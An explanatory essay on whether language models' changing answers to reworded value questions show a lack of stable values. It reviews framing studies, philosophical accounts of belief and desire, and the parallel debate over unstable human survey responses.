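# Whether framing instability shows that language models lack stable values

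## Value questions, framing tests and four explanations of unstable answers

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. To find out what these models favour, researchers often ask them value questions, such as whom a self-driving car should spare, who was in the wrong in a family quarrel, or how much tradition matters. The answers often change when only the wording, the order of the options or the answer format changes. Some researchers conclude that the models have no values. Others think that the models have values but the questions measure them poorly, or that a model can answer as many different characters. The dispute matters in practice because people who publish a model's "value profile" usually mean it as a guide to what the model will do in other situations.

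### How a chat model produces an answer

Developers make a chat model in two stages. In pre-training, they train a neural network on enormous amounts of text until it predicts well what comes next in a document. This produces a base model, which they refine for its intended use in post-training. One common post-training method, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes, is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward outputs that match people's preferences and penalise those that do not.

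A chat model works by continuing a text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain in *The Persona Selection Model* that the software places a person's question in a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and the model completes the Assistant's turn one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the most likely token. Each answer is therefore one draw from a range of possible answers, and anything in the dialogue can shift that range, including the label on an option or an unrelated remark about the weather.

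A value, as used here, is a lasting disposition to rank some outcomes or actions above others across many situations. A preference is a ranking of one particular option over another. Choosing honesty over tact in one dilemma shows a preference. Evidence of a value would require a series of such choices, both at work and at home, and in differently worded dilemmas. Elicitation is the whole procedure researchers use to obtain preferences, consisting of the prompt, the answer options, the format and the scoring.

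Framing instability is a change in a model's answer when the question is put differently but the choice stays the same. Its usual measure is the flip rate, the share of questions whose answer changes between two presentations. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, write it as

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\#\{y_{\text{base}} \neq y_{\text{frame}}\}}{N}$$

where $y_{\text{base}}$ is the answer to the original version, $y_{\text{frame}}$ the answer to the reframed one, and $N$ the number of questions. It is a blunt measure. A model that picks option A in 51% of draws needs only a nudge before its majority answer flips, while a model that picks A in 95% of draws needs a large push, and both flips count as one. For this reason Hwang and colleagues also record how far the probabilities moved.

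### Three kinds of variation

A model's answers to the same prompt can differ because the software draws them at random. To separate this sampling noise from the effects of framing, researchers have to run the identical prompt several times. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) used four wordings of each of 14 ethical scenarios, ran each wording 30 times on 23 models, and tested whether the answers differed between wordings by more than chance would produce.

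Framing instability in the strict sense occurs when a model's answer changes because a choice is presented differently, though the choice itself is the same. Oh and Demberg (2025) give a clear example in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*. They asked Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. When they relabelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" but kept the same people in the road and in the car, the model almost always picked (B) or gave no usable answer, and nearly all the preferences that earlier work had inferred from its choices reversed.

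Other edits change what is at stake, so a different answer is not a sign of instability. If a new version of the dilemma adds three children to one of the groups, the model's answer may well change, and a model that ignored the addition would be judging poorly.

It is hard to reframe a choice without altering it. Hwang and colleagues designed their test to keep the facts fixed, and found an average flip rate of 28.6%. But in one of their examples, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate", and someone who read only the second phrase would reasonably picture a different post. Elkins and Chun have a subtler version of this problem, because they count disagreement with "they should not do it" as endorsement of the act. A respondent who thinks the act is permissible but optional can disagree with both "should" and "should not" without contradiction, and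 would be scored as highly unstable.

### One framing test from start to finish

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) test all three kinds of variation. They took 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. The posts date from January to March 2025, a period chosen to make them less likely to be in the models' training data. Four models judged the posts: GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. Each had to choose one of five verdicts (the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or there is too little information) and explain the choice in a paragraph. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran each original post three times and compared all other results with the majority verdict.

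A fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrote every post in eleven ways while keeping the core conflict (who did what to whom) the same. Two people checked 100 of the rewrites and judged that all of them kept the conflict intact. Three of the eleven kinds of rewrite were surface edits, such as cutting a background sentence or mentioning that the day was warm. Two changed the point of view, retelling the story either in the first person without the forum's slang or in the third person about "the main person". The other six were persuasion edits, which added a sentence in which the narrator admits guilt or denies it, reports what friends think, or says that one of the parties has behaved this way before.

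In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the post the same and changed the protocol, meaning how they asked for the verdict. One version required the model to give its explanation before its verdict. Another moved the instructions into the system message, a separate slot for standing instructions. The last removed the instructions, so the model saw only the dilemma and replied freely. Another model then sorted the reply into one of the five verdicts.

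| Change | Flip rate, all models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Surface edits | 7.5% | 7.1–8.2% |
| Persuasion edits | 10.8% | 10.0–12.1% |
| Point of view | 24.3% | 17.2–30.2% |
| Explanation before verdict | 22.8% | 13–30% |
| Instructions in system message | 22.5% | 11–39% |
| No instructions | 55.0% | 47–69% |
| Identical prompt, three runs not unanimous | 8.3% | 3.9–13.4% |

The protocol figures rest on 100 unedited posts per model, the others on the full set.

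Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the bottom row as a noise floor and conclude that surface edits change verdicts little more than repeated sampling does. That is roughly right, though the comparison makes the models look more stable than they are. The bottom row counts a post whenever any of three runs disagrees, while a flip requires one new answer to differ from the majority of three. If a model wavers between two verdicts, chance produces a flip only a third to two thirds as often as it produces a disagreement among three runs, so chance alone should flip about 3% to 6% of posts. GPT-4.1 flipped on 7.3% of surface edits against a noise floor of 3.9%, so trivial edits probably had some effect on that model at least.

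The point-of-view result is far above any plausible noise, but its cause is less clear because the instructions changed along with the story. The original prompt used the forum's own labels, while the retold versions used new ones, such as "Main_At_Fault". The 24.3% therefore measures the combined effect of changing the narration and the question. Hwang and colleagues list the study among those in which the facts may vary along with the framing, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva themselves concede that a retelling can change how intentional an act seems or how close the people involved seem to be.

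Persuasion edits are the hardest to classify as changes in framing or changes in stakes. In one post, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's wish for caffeinated tea, given that caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one. The edit replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three of the four then blamed him. The events were the same, but the narrator no longer doubted himself, and a human reader might also judge him more harshly for that. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva therefore separate these edits from those they expect to leave the verdict unchanged.

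The two structured protocol changes give the cleanest evidence of framing instability because the dilemma's wording stays the same. However, moving the instructions to the system message also involved slightly rewording them, and the effect varied widely between models. The move flipped 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11% of Claude 3.7's.

The 55% for the version without instructions is less reliable, because the model was not asked for a verdict and 21% of the replies contained none. The model that sorted the replies also matched each of two human raters on only about half of a small validation set, although agreement was much better on whether a reply blamed the narrator. There the shift was large. On a sample balanced across verdicts, the models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases under the standard protocol and in 9.2% without instructions.

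Claude 3.7 gave the same verdict under all three structured protocols on 67.8% of items, and writing out extended reasoning first raised this only to 69.2%. Verdicts were most likely to flip under an edit on posts where identical runs already disagreed, and verdicts against the other party were the most stable, so the averages combine fairly steady judgments with nearly random ones.

Developers have since replaced all four models. Elkins and Chun's audit includes later ones. Each model's score is the gap, from 0 to 1, between its highest and lowest rates of endorsing an act across the four wordings. The mean score was 0.52. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0 in medicine, education, business, science, war and law, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 in medicine and 1 in finance. This kind of instability is evidently not a fixed feature of language models, and it can vary by subject within one model.

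### Four explanations

One explanation is that the model has no lasting ranking of values, so the wording, the option order and chance produce each answer. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) comes close to this view for cultural values, based on tests in which changes in option order and answer format shifted the replies of five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

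The persona explanation builds on Marks and colleagues' account, in which a model learns during pre-training to simulate the many characters in its training text. Each character may have steady values, but rewording a question can change which character, or mixture of characters, answers.

Another possibility is that the model has values but the prompt distorts how it expresses them, as a leading question can with a person. Smolin and Wilder (2026) support the parallel claim about beliefs in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They found that in highly capable models, a single hidden quantity inferred from some of a model's answers predicted its other answers well.

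The fourth explanation is that the questionnaire or test is at fault, because it was designed for humans and its items concern something that does not structure the model's behaviour. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, found that different questionnaires gave similar profiles of the same model, but that those profiles poorly matched the replies the model favoured for everyday queries.

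Distorting prompts and bad instruments are easy to confuse because in both cases the fault lies in the question. Suppose a model ranks honesty above tact but also leans towards whichever option comes first. Its answers will flip when the order flips. A researcher can cancel the lean and recover the ranking by asking in both orders and averaging the results. Suppose instead that a questionnaire has items on the importance of tradition, and the model rates them highly because they sound commendable. Averaging over orders may give a very consistent score. But if the model's advice to people planning a wedding or leaving a family business follows no pattern related to tradition, the score describes nothing outside the questionnaire, and the researcher needs different questions because correcting the answers will not make the score useful. A bad instrument can therefore produce perfectly steady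 answers, so stability alone does not establish a value.

The explanations can be true together or apply to different questions. A model might rank people above pets however the question is worded, but have no settled view on who should apologise first after a quarrel. The fall in blame from 38.2% to 9.2% fits more than one explanation. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that the structured prompt elicits a "moral judge" persona that is not the model's usual manner. But the forum's labels might equally push a stable, milder judgment towards blame, or Reddit's five verdicts might poorly describe what the model does when a user simply asks for help.

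## When inconsistency would count against having values

The argument from framing instability to the absence of values is short:

1. If a model had a value that settled a choice, it would give the same answer every time it faced that choice.
2. The model gives different answers to the same choice when only the presentation changes.
3. So the model has no value that settles that choice.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and tests such as van Nuenen and Sachdeva's support the second premise when the reframing doesn't change the choice the model faces. Whether the first premise is true depends on what it takes to have a value. Philosophers disagree about that, mostly in work on beliefs and desires, and the four standards below differ in how much inconsistency they allow.

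In a hypothetical case, a user's friend has put a private dinner on expenses, and the manager has asked the user about it. The user asks a model whether to tell the truth or cover for the friend. A researcher writes 100 wordings of the question with the same facts and the same two options, puts the honest option first in 50 of them, runs each wording several times and records the most common answer. The model recommends telling the truth in 85 wordings and covering for the friend in 15.

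A model's answers can change often with the wording and still lean clearly towards one side. Two of these wordings picked at random will disagree about 26% of the time, close to the average flip rate that Hwang and colleagues measured. But if each wording were equally likely to produce either answer, a split this lopsided in favour of honesty would occur less than once in a billion tries.

Read strictly, the first premise makes a single dissenting wording enough to rule out a value. None of the four standards is that strict.

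### Desires as the best explanation of behaviour

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald 2024) describes interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs and desires if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well, whatever its internal workings. On this view, inconsistent behaviour counts against a system having a desire only if it makes that explanation worse than its rivals.

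In the expenses case, a rival explanation is that the model tends to pick whichever option comes first. Suppose it recommended honesty in all 50 wordings that listed honesty first and in 35 of the 50 that listed it second. A desire for honesty then predicts 85 of the answers and the rule "take the first option" predicts 65, so an interpretationist would still attribute the desire and add a mild lean towards the first option. If the counts had been 50 and 5, the rule would predict 95 answers and the desire 55. On this view, that kind of inconsistency would rule out attributing the desire, because the presentation predicts the answers better than any goal does.

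Even the favourable split is weak evidence of a value, since it comes from one dilemma. If the model has the same desire in other situations, it should also point out errors in its own earlier advice and decline to write false references. The test has to use new cases, because one can fit a utility function to almost any record of past choices.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) call instability "potentially the most serious threat" to explaining language models through beliefs and desires. They sketch two replies. The first is that every conversation produces a separate agent with its own desires. Each wording in the example opened a new conversation, so there would be 85 agents that favour honesty and 15 that favour loyalty, and none of them contradicted itself. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, similarly ties a model's "quasi-desires"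 to a single conversation thread. Someone who accepts this reply can reject the second premise, but must give up the idea that the disposition lasts, because a desire that ends with the conversation doesn't indicate what the model will recommend to the next user.

Their other reply is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, produces the varied answers. The model would then have a value, though not honesty. If the goal is to please the user, the 15 loyal answers should come from wordings that hint that the user wants to protect the friend. If they come instead from wordings that happen to list loyalty first, that goal does not explain them.

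Goldstein and Levinstein also point to coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs. These agents break a task into parts, write code, test it and try again when it fails, and it is hard to describe this without mentioning goals. But the user's instructions supply those goals. Success shows that a model can pursue a goal it has been given, but doesn't show what it would favour without one. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence inconclusive and propose testing how a model's strategies in games change with the prompt.

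### Dispositions with exceptions

Schwitzgebel (2025) holds in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* that to believe something is to be disposed to say, do, feel and infer the things that go with believing it. He calls the view superficialism because what produces these dispositions, whether neurons or software, doesn't affect whether the belief exists. His earlier draft *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (2012) gives the same kind of account of desires and other attitudes, so the view extends fairly easily to values.

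These dispositions hold only when other things are equal. Schwitzgebel imagines someone who finds plaid dungarees hideous. She would normally refuse to wear them, but she might put on a pair to repel an unwanted suitor, precisely because she finds them hideous. Behaviour that looks inconsistent can therefore be part of having the attitude. But when a model's choice flips because it favours whichever option is labelled B, the value doesn't explain the flip, so the flip counts against the model having that value.

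Schwitzgebel thinks that full belief probably involves conscious experience, so he defines "belief*" for machines, which doesn't require consciousness. A language model has a belief* if it states the claim when asked, relies on it when it is relevant to something else, rarely says the opposite, draws the obvious consequences, and continues to do all this unless it gets new evidence. A similar test for honesty would include whether the model objects, without being asked, when a user drafts a misleading CV. Framing tests check only whether the model gives the same answer to a direct question when the framing changes.

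In his example of failure, from early 2025, ChatGPT 4.5 was asked whether waffles are better than eggs and sometimes chose waffles, sometimes chose eggs, and sometimes would not choose. He concludes that it probably had no belief* about this, though the example shows an unstable preference at least as clearly. He sets no numerical threshold, partly because people are inconsistent too, and says an attribution need only be good enough for the purpose at hand. An 85% lean is good enough for predicting the model's usual advice about expenses, but not for a firm that wants the model to answer auditors unsupervised, since about one wording in seven would produce a cover-up. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel argues that some cases lie between having a belief and lacking it, and that we should respond to them by describing the dispositions in more detail.

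Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested this standard on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning. The models chose between two options, for example two drugs, that differed in efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each attribute was low, medium or high, and neither option was better on everything. Freedman and Toni then fitted a weight for each attribute to the choices from 400 problems, using

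$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f d_f$$

where $p$ is the probability of choosing option A, $d_f$ is A's advantage on attribute $f$, $\beta_f$ is that attribute's weight and $\beta_0$ is a general lean towards A. On 100 new problems the fitted weights predicted 80.4% of choices. Treating all attributes as equally important was 11% less accurate.

When Freedman and Toni presented each problem to the same models in four arrangements, three times each, two answers to the same problem agreed only 73% of the time. The invented model in the expenses case is about as unstable, since two of its answers would agree about 74% of the time. The real models' answers varied so much that no rule based only on the attributes could predict much more than 84% of them. The fitted weights come close to this limit, so most of what was predictable in the choices followed a steady ranking of the attributes.

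The models' own explanations were less reliable. The attribute a model named as most important was also the most influential one in the fitted equation 61% of the time. In 314 cases where the two differed, removing the equation's top attribute changed the model's choice 59% of the time, and removing the attribute the model had named changed it 36% of the time.

Freedman and Toni conclude that the models have a weak form of belief, limited to the decision at hand. Even such a belief is not yet a value, because the prompt told the models what to aim for, such as the best outcome for patients over five years. The weights may therefore reflect what a model takes to be good for patients and be little evidence of what it would favour if nobody had set the aim.

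### States inside the model

Representational views hold that a system has a belief or desire only if an internal state stands for the relevant thing and plays the right part in causing what the system does. Researchers can look for such states in a language model by training a probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts a quantity from the network's internal activity. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a small model that Li and colleagues (2023) trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no description of the board. Probes classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%.

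A model can meet this standard while giving many inconsistent answers, provided its internal state is steady and still affects some of them. Suppose a probe found the same ranking of honesty over loyalty in all 100 wordings of the expenses case, and the 15 loyal answers arose because a separate bias towards the first option overrode that ranking. A representationalist could say that the model ranked honesty higher throughout. If the internal ranking reversed in those 15 wordings, the instability would be in the model's representations as well as its answers. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether representations that fail to guide behaviour stably across prompts can count as beliefs, and the same doubt applies to values. A ranking that a probe can read but that has no effect on any answer would fail this standard completely.

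A model that never changes its answer can also fail the standard. If all 100 wordings contained the phrase "tell the truth", a model that favoured that phrase would recommend honesty every time without representing honesty as more important than any other consideration.

Goldstein and Levinstein expect representational questions to be easier to settle than interpretationist ones, because researchers have complete access to a model's internals. Critics doubt that internals alone can settle them. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues for starting from behaviour, and Schwitzgebel, in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, objects that representationalism assumes too much about how minds are built. Their doubt is reasonable in the expenses case, where it would be hard to justify calling an internal quantity a ranking of honesty without first seeing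 that it goes with honest recommendations.

### Requirements written for beliefs

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for calling a representation inside a model a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. The representation should be mostly right on matters the model ought to get right (accuracy), be consistent (coherence), work across many subjects (uniformity), and guide what the model does (use).

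Coherence comes closest to the first premise of the argument. It requires, among other things, that a belief stay the same when a sentence is rephrased without changing its meaning. But Herrmann and Levinstein apply this requirement to the belief that a researcher extracts from the network, and they doubt that anyone can find stable beliefs from a model's behaviour alone. A failure of coherence can also come from the extraction method. In earlier work, they tested a probe that had seemed to detect what a model believed. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. They took this to show that the probe was unreliable, and did not conclude that the model lacked beliefs about Paris.

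Three of the requirements, coherence, uniformity and use, carry over to values. A coherent ranking that puts honesty above loyalty and loyalty above tact should also put honesty above tact, and it should stay the same whether the question is which act is better or which is worse. Uniformity matters even more for values than for beliefs, because a value has to show up across many situations. The use requirement applies to values without change.

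The accuracy standard does not carry over from beliefs to values, because researchers have no correct ranking of honesty and loyalty to check a model against. Herrmann and Levinstein want accuracy partly because true beliefs help to explain why a model performs well, but a ranking of honesty over loyalty cannot be true in the way a claim about Paris can. Researchers could check a probe on easy choices, such as whether to help a user or insult them, but that would test the probe without settling the disputed ranking.

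Herrmann and Levinstein warn that coherence alone is too weak a test for belief, because many other things are coherent, such as whether most Westerners accept a claim. A probe for values could likewise pick up what most people would approve of, and do so with perfect consistency. Accuracy helps narrow the candidates for beliefs, but values lack that criterion, so identifying them depends more on use and uniformity.

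By these requirements, 85 out of 100 is a fairly good result on one part of coherence, but it doesn't test uniformity and gives only indirect evidence of use. The lower the score on rewording, the weaker the case for a value would be. The case would fail entirely if the extracted ranking changed with every trivial edit, whichever extraction method researchers used, or if the ranking had no influence on the answers.

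### A denial that stable answers would not refute

Some philosophers deny that language models have attitudes for reasons largely unrelated to flips. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words mean something on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and that language models cannot have such intentions. For example, "bat" can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and the speaker's intention determines which.

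They give three main reasons for denying models even implicit intentions and beliefs. First, before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens and replaces each with a number. This discards information about which units carry meaning and gives "bat" the same number in both senses. Second, training teaches the model to predict tokens, so any beliefs it had would be about which tokens tend to occur together. Third, a person who gives directions to New York University draws on memories of the place, while the model only calculates which token is likely to come next. They also mention that random sampling can produce inconsistent answers to one question, but their argument doesn't depend on this. If the model in the expenses case recommended honesty in all 100 wordings, the three reasons would still apply, because its tokens, its training and its way of producing an answer would be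 the same.

A reply to Hattiangadi and Schoubye has to dispute their account of how models work. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that only the first numerical encoding of a word ignores its neighbours. The network then updates the encoding using the surrounding words, so "bat" can have different encodings in a sentence about caves and one about cricket. They also argue that representing the world can be an efficient way to predict text, and the Othello model gives this some support. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can answer that any set of numbers can be interpreted in many ways. Further measurements of how often models change their answers when a question is reframed would not settle this disagreement, whether the rates were high or low.

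If their conclusion is right, the model's recommendation to tell the truth is not an assertion and expresses no desire. But the model could still have a lasting tendency to produce text that steers people towards honesty, and the people it advised would have reason to care about that tendency.

### Absent, weak, local and indifferent

Suppose a standard does allow for values in language models. Flipped answers are then compatible with several different states of the model. A simple formula, similar in form to Freedman and Toni's, helps to separate them. The pull towards the honest answer in a given wording is

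$$\text{pull} = (h - l) + b$$

where $h$ is the weight that the honest option has for the model, $l$ is the weight of the loyal option, and $b$ is whatever the wording adds through order, labels or tone. The model usually recommends honesty when the pull is positive.

| State | Weights | Effect of a small change in the stakes | Similar choices elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| No value | Neither $h$ nor $l$ depends on what is at stake | None that holds across wordings | No common pattern |
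| Weak value | $h$ slightly above $l$ | Moves answers the expected way and can reverse them | Same slight lean |
| Local value | $h$ well above $l$ in some contexts only | Rarely reverses answers in those contexts | Lean disappears or reverses |
| Indifference | $h$ and $l$ about equal | Tips the balance towards the improved option | Near-ties where the stakes are similar |

In the expenses case, 15 wordings pushed the model towards loyalty by more than the gap between $h$ and $l$. The count does not show how large that gap is, because a strong value combined with strong pushes can produce the same 85 recommendations of honesty as a weak value combined with mild ones. Changing the stakes while keeping the wordings fixed would help to distinguish these two cases. If the dinner cost $40 and the model still recommends honesty about as often when the friend stands to lose a job, the gap is probably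 large.

Indifference is easy to mistake for having no value, since both can produce an even split once the researcher has balanced the order of the options. But if one of two charities can help a few more people with the same money, a model that was indifferent between them should start choosing that one more consistently. It should also accept "either" as an answer when that is offered. A model with no relevant value would keep following the wording. An intermediate case is a model that gives weight to both honesty and loyalty but has no settled ranking of them. A small improvement to either option might not change its choices, even though it has both values.

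An average can hide the fact that a value is local, meaning that the model applies it only to some kinds of wording. Suppose 80 of the 100 wordings are formal and 20 are chatty, and all 15 loyal answers come from the chatty ones. The model then recommends honesty in every formal wording but in only 5 of the 20 chatty ones. The overall score of 85 describes neither group, and a user who writes casually would be wrong to rely on it.

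## How the same dispute went over unstable human opinions

People's answers to value and policy questions are unstable too, and political scientists have argued about why since the 1960s. In January 1980, interviewers for an American election study asked people how hard the United States should try to get along with Russia, and whether the government should cut services to reduce spending. In June they asked the same people the same questions again. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, report that only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times, compared with the roughly 30% who would have done so by chance.

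Context also changes people's answers. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the country. In another group, which was first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters, 73% were willing.

### Converse and the random answerers

The political scientist Philip Converse gave the bleakest explanation in 1964 and returned to it in 1970. He used a study that asked the same Americans the same policy questions three times over four years. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance.

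The pattern across all three interviews struck him more. If people had been changing their minds gradually, their first answers should have predicted their third answers less well than their second answers did. In fact the two predicted about equally well. Converse concluded that the public consisted of a hard core who never changed sides and a remainder who answered almost at random because they had no opinion. He called their answers "nonattitudes". If a share $s$ of people hold firm opinions and everyone else tosses a coin, the chance that two answers match is

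$$P(\text{match}) = s + \frac{1-s}{2}$$

so 13 matches in 20 imply that $s$ is 0.3. The time between interviews makes no difference, because firm opinions stay put and one coin toss carries no information about the next.

This account almost perfectly fitted the question of whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power. Converse estimated that fewer than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on it. The account fitted other questions less well, and he supposed that on those a small third group had genuinely changed their minds.

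### Achen and the noisy questions

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, reanalysed the data and attributed nearly all of the inconsistency to vague questions and answer categories. Someone may have a settled view of public spending and still not know whether it belongs at point 3 or point 5 of a seven-point scale.

The standard way to express this treats each answer as a true opinion plus a random error, $x = T + e$. Reliability, written $\rho$, is the share of the variation in answers that comes from $T$. Errors widen the spread of answers at each interview, but because they are independent they add nothing to what two interviews have in common. With equal reliability at both times,

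$$r_{\text{observed}} = \rho \times r_{\text{true}}$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation between people's true opinions at the two times. If nobody's opinion changes at all and the question has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation is only 0.5. A researcher who overlooked the error would take this for a fickle public.

With three interviews, researchers can estimate reliability and change separately. If true opinions drift step by step, the reliability equals $r_{12}\,r_{23}/r_{13}$, where $r_{12}$ is the observed correlation between the first and second interviews, and so on. In Converse's data the three correlations were about equal. If all three equal $r$, the reliability is $r$ and the true stability is 1. A perfectly stable public answering noisy questions would therefore produce the same pattern that Converse took as a sign of people answering at random.

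More interviews could distinguish the two accounts. Suppose a question has two equally popular answers, and 65% of people give the same answer in any two interviews. On Converse's account, 30% of people have a fixed opinion and the rest answer at random. On the pure error account, everyone has a fixed opinion and reports it correctly about 77% of the time. Both accounts imply that 47.5% of people will give the same answer in all three interviews, so three interviews can't distinguish them. After ten interviews, 30% of people would still never have switched on Converse's account, compared with about 8% on the error account. But people asked the same question ten times will start to remember their answers, and over a longer period some will really change their minds.

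Converse had anticipated the objection that his questions were unreliable. He found that people who had brought up an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much steadier answers on it, approaching the stability of party loyalty. Later work that Zaller and Feldman cite also found less random variation among people who know more about politics. These findings count against any account in which everyone has an equally firm opinion and equally large errors, though they don't show that less informed people have no opinions.

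### What averaging can and cannot repair

If the trouble is random error, asking more questions should cure it, because independent errors tend to cancel. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of $k$ items that each have reliability $\rho$ and measure the same thing:

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Averaging ten items that each have a reliability of 0.3 gives a reliability of $3/3.7$, or about 0.81. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder applied this idea to American surveys in 2008. When they averaged many questions on the same broad issue, such as economic policy, people's positions were far more stable than single answers had suggested. This is good evidence that single questions understate how stable people's broad leanings are, but weaker evidence that a person has a view on any particular housing bill.

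A reliable average also doesn't prove that most people hold firm opinions. Suppose 30% of respondents always take the same side on all ten questions and 70% toss a coin every time. Each firm respondent scores at the same end of the scale in both interviews, and the coin tossers land near the middle in both. The average still has a reliability of 0.81, although most respondents have no opinion on any of the questions. To rule this out, researchers have to look at how individuals answer repeated questions as well as at correlations across the group.

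Averaging also does not remove any bias that every item shares. Suppose that 20% of the variation in answers to each item comes from the value of interest, 10% from acquiescence (a habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content), and 70% from random error. Averaging ten items cuts the random part to a tenth. The reliability is again 0.81, because the habit is as repeatable as the value, but the value accounts for only 54% of the variation in the averaged scores. Adding more items would never raise that share above 67%.

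### Opinions put together while answering

Zaller and Feldman rejected Converse and Achen's shared assumption that a person with a real attitude on an issue has a single one, which a good question would reveal. They proposed that most people hold a mixture of "considerations", or reasons for favouring one side or the other. When asked a question, people average the considerations at the top of their minds. Recent events and earlier questions make some considerations more likely to come to mind.

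In May, one teacher in a 1987 study said the government should spend more because schools were in crisis. A month later the same teacher said it should spend less because it was too big, and didn't mention schools. The teacher understood the question both times and didn't answer at random.

Under this theory, a person can have a stable tendency and still give unstable answers. If 80% of a person's considerations favour the liberal side and each answer rests on a single consideration, two answers will disagree 32% of the time. If each answer follows the majority of five considerations, disagreement falls to about 11%. This would explain why people who think more about politics answer more consistently, without assuming that everyone else has no considerations to draw on.

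To test this, Zaller and Feldman interviewed people twice, a month apart, and each time asked what had gone through their minds as they answered. On whether government should guarantee jobs and a good standard of living, people whose remarks all favored the same side gave the same answer both times in 91% of cases. Among those whose remarks were evenly divided, the figure was 50%, though there were only seven such people. Remarks from a single interview hardly predicted stability, which suggests that people often don't notice the conflict while they are answering. Coders disagreed on 10% to 15% of cases, and people may have made up reasons after choosing, both of which weaken the evidence. Zaller later wrote that the fuller theory he built on this idea overlooks some attitudes that are harder to shape.

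Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, have since tested several of these explanations with 59 new surveys. In most of them, respondents chose between two candidates described by a list of attributes, answered a few similar questions, and then faced the first choice again without noticing. In the 53 surveys used for the main estimate, an average of 23% changed their answer. Better wording did not significantly reduce switching in any of four experiments. Asking the same priming question before the choice both times, to bring the same consideration to mind, made almost no difference. This is a problem for a simple version of Zaller and Feldman's theory, though many other considerations could still have varied.

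Jenke and King conclude that much of the instability is "intrinsic human stochasticity", randomness in how people turn a preference into an answer. In one experiment, they told respondents that candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice, and asked for votes in four separate contests. The best strategy is to pick A every time, but 45% did not. People may have been matching their votes to the odds, which would make two answers differ 37.5% of the time. Some may also have deliberately split their votes to hedge, so the result does not prove that any single answer was random. Their finding about time is easier to interpret. They randomly assigned people a time limit for each choice, and about half of those given two seconds switched, compared with 26% of those given six.

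### Preferences that depend on how people are asked

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic studied a systematic inconsistency in people's preferences. In their best-known experiments, people compared a bet offering a good chance of a small prize with one offering a small chance of a large prize. Many chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Choosing and pricing ought to give the same ranking, a requirement economists call procedure invariance. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic takes such reversals as evidence that people often construct their preferences when asked. The 2006 book of the same title raises the question of in what sense preferences exist if different procedures put the options in different orders.

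The Spearman-Brown formula doesn't help here, because averaging a thousand choices and a thousand prices would produce two precise rankings that contradict each other. A better remedy is to work out how each procedure affects the answer. *Utility Invariance Despite Labile Preferences* (1995) defends this approach, arguing that with suitable models of each task, the underlying values can stay constant while the expressed preferences change. For example, people may give more weight to the size of a prize when they answer in dollars, even though they value the prize the same. As with any fitted utility function, the recovered values still have to predict answers in a new task.

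### Framing effects on human moral judgments

In the best-known framing test in people, participants choose between two programmes to fight a disease that is expected to kill 600 people. One group is told that the first programme would save 200 people for certain and that the second has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Another group is given the same programmes, described by how many people would die. In the original experiment, 72% preferred the certain option when told that 200 people would be saved, and 22% preferred it when told that 400 would die.

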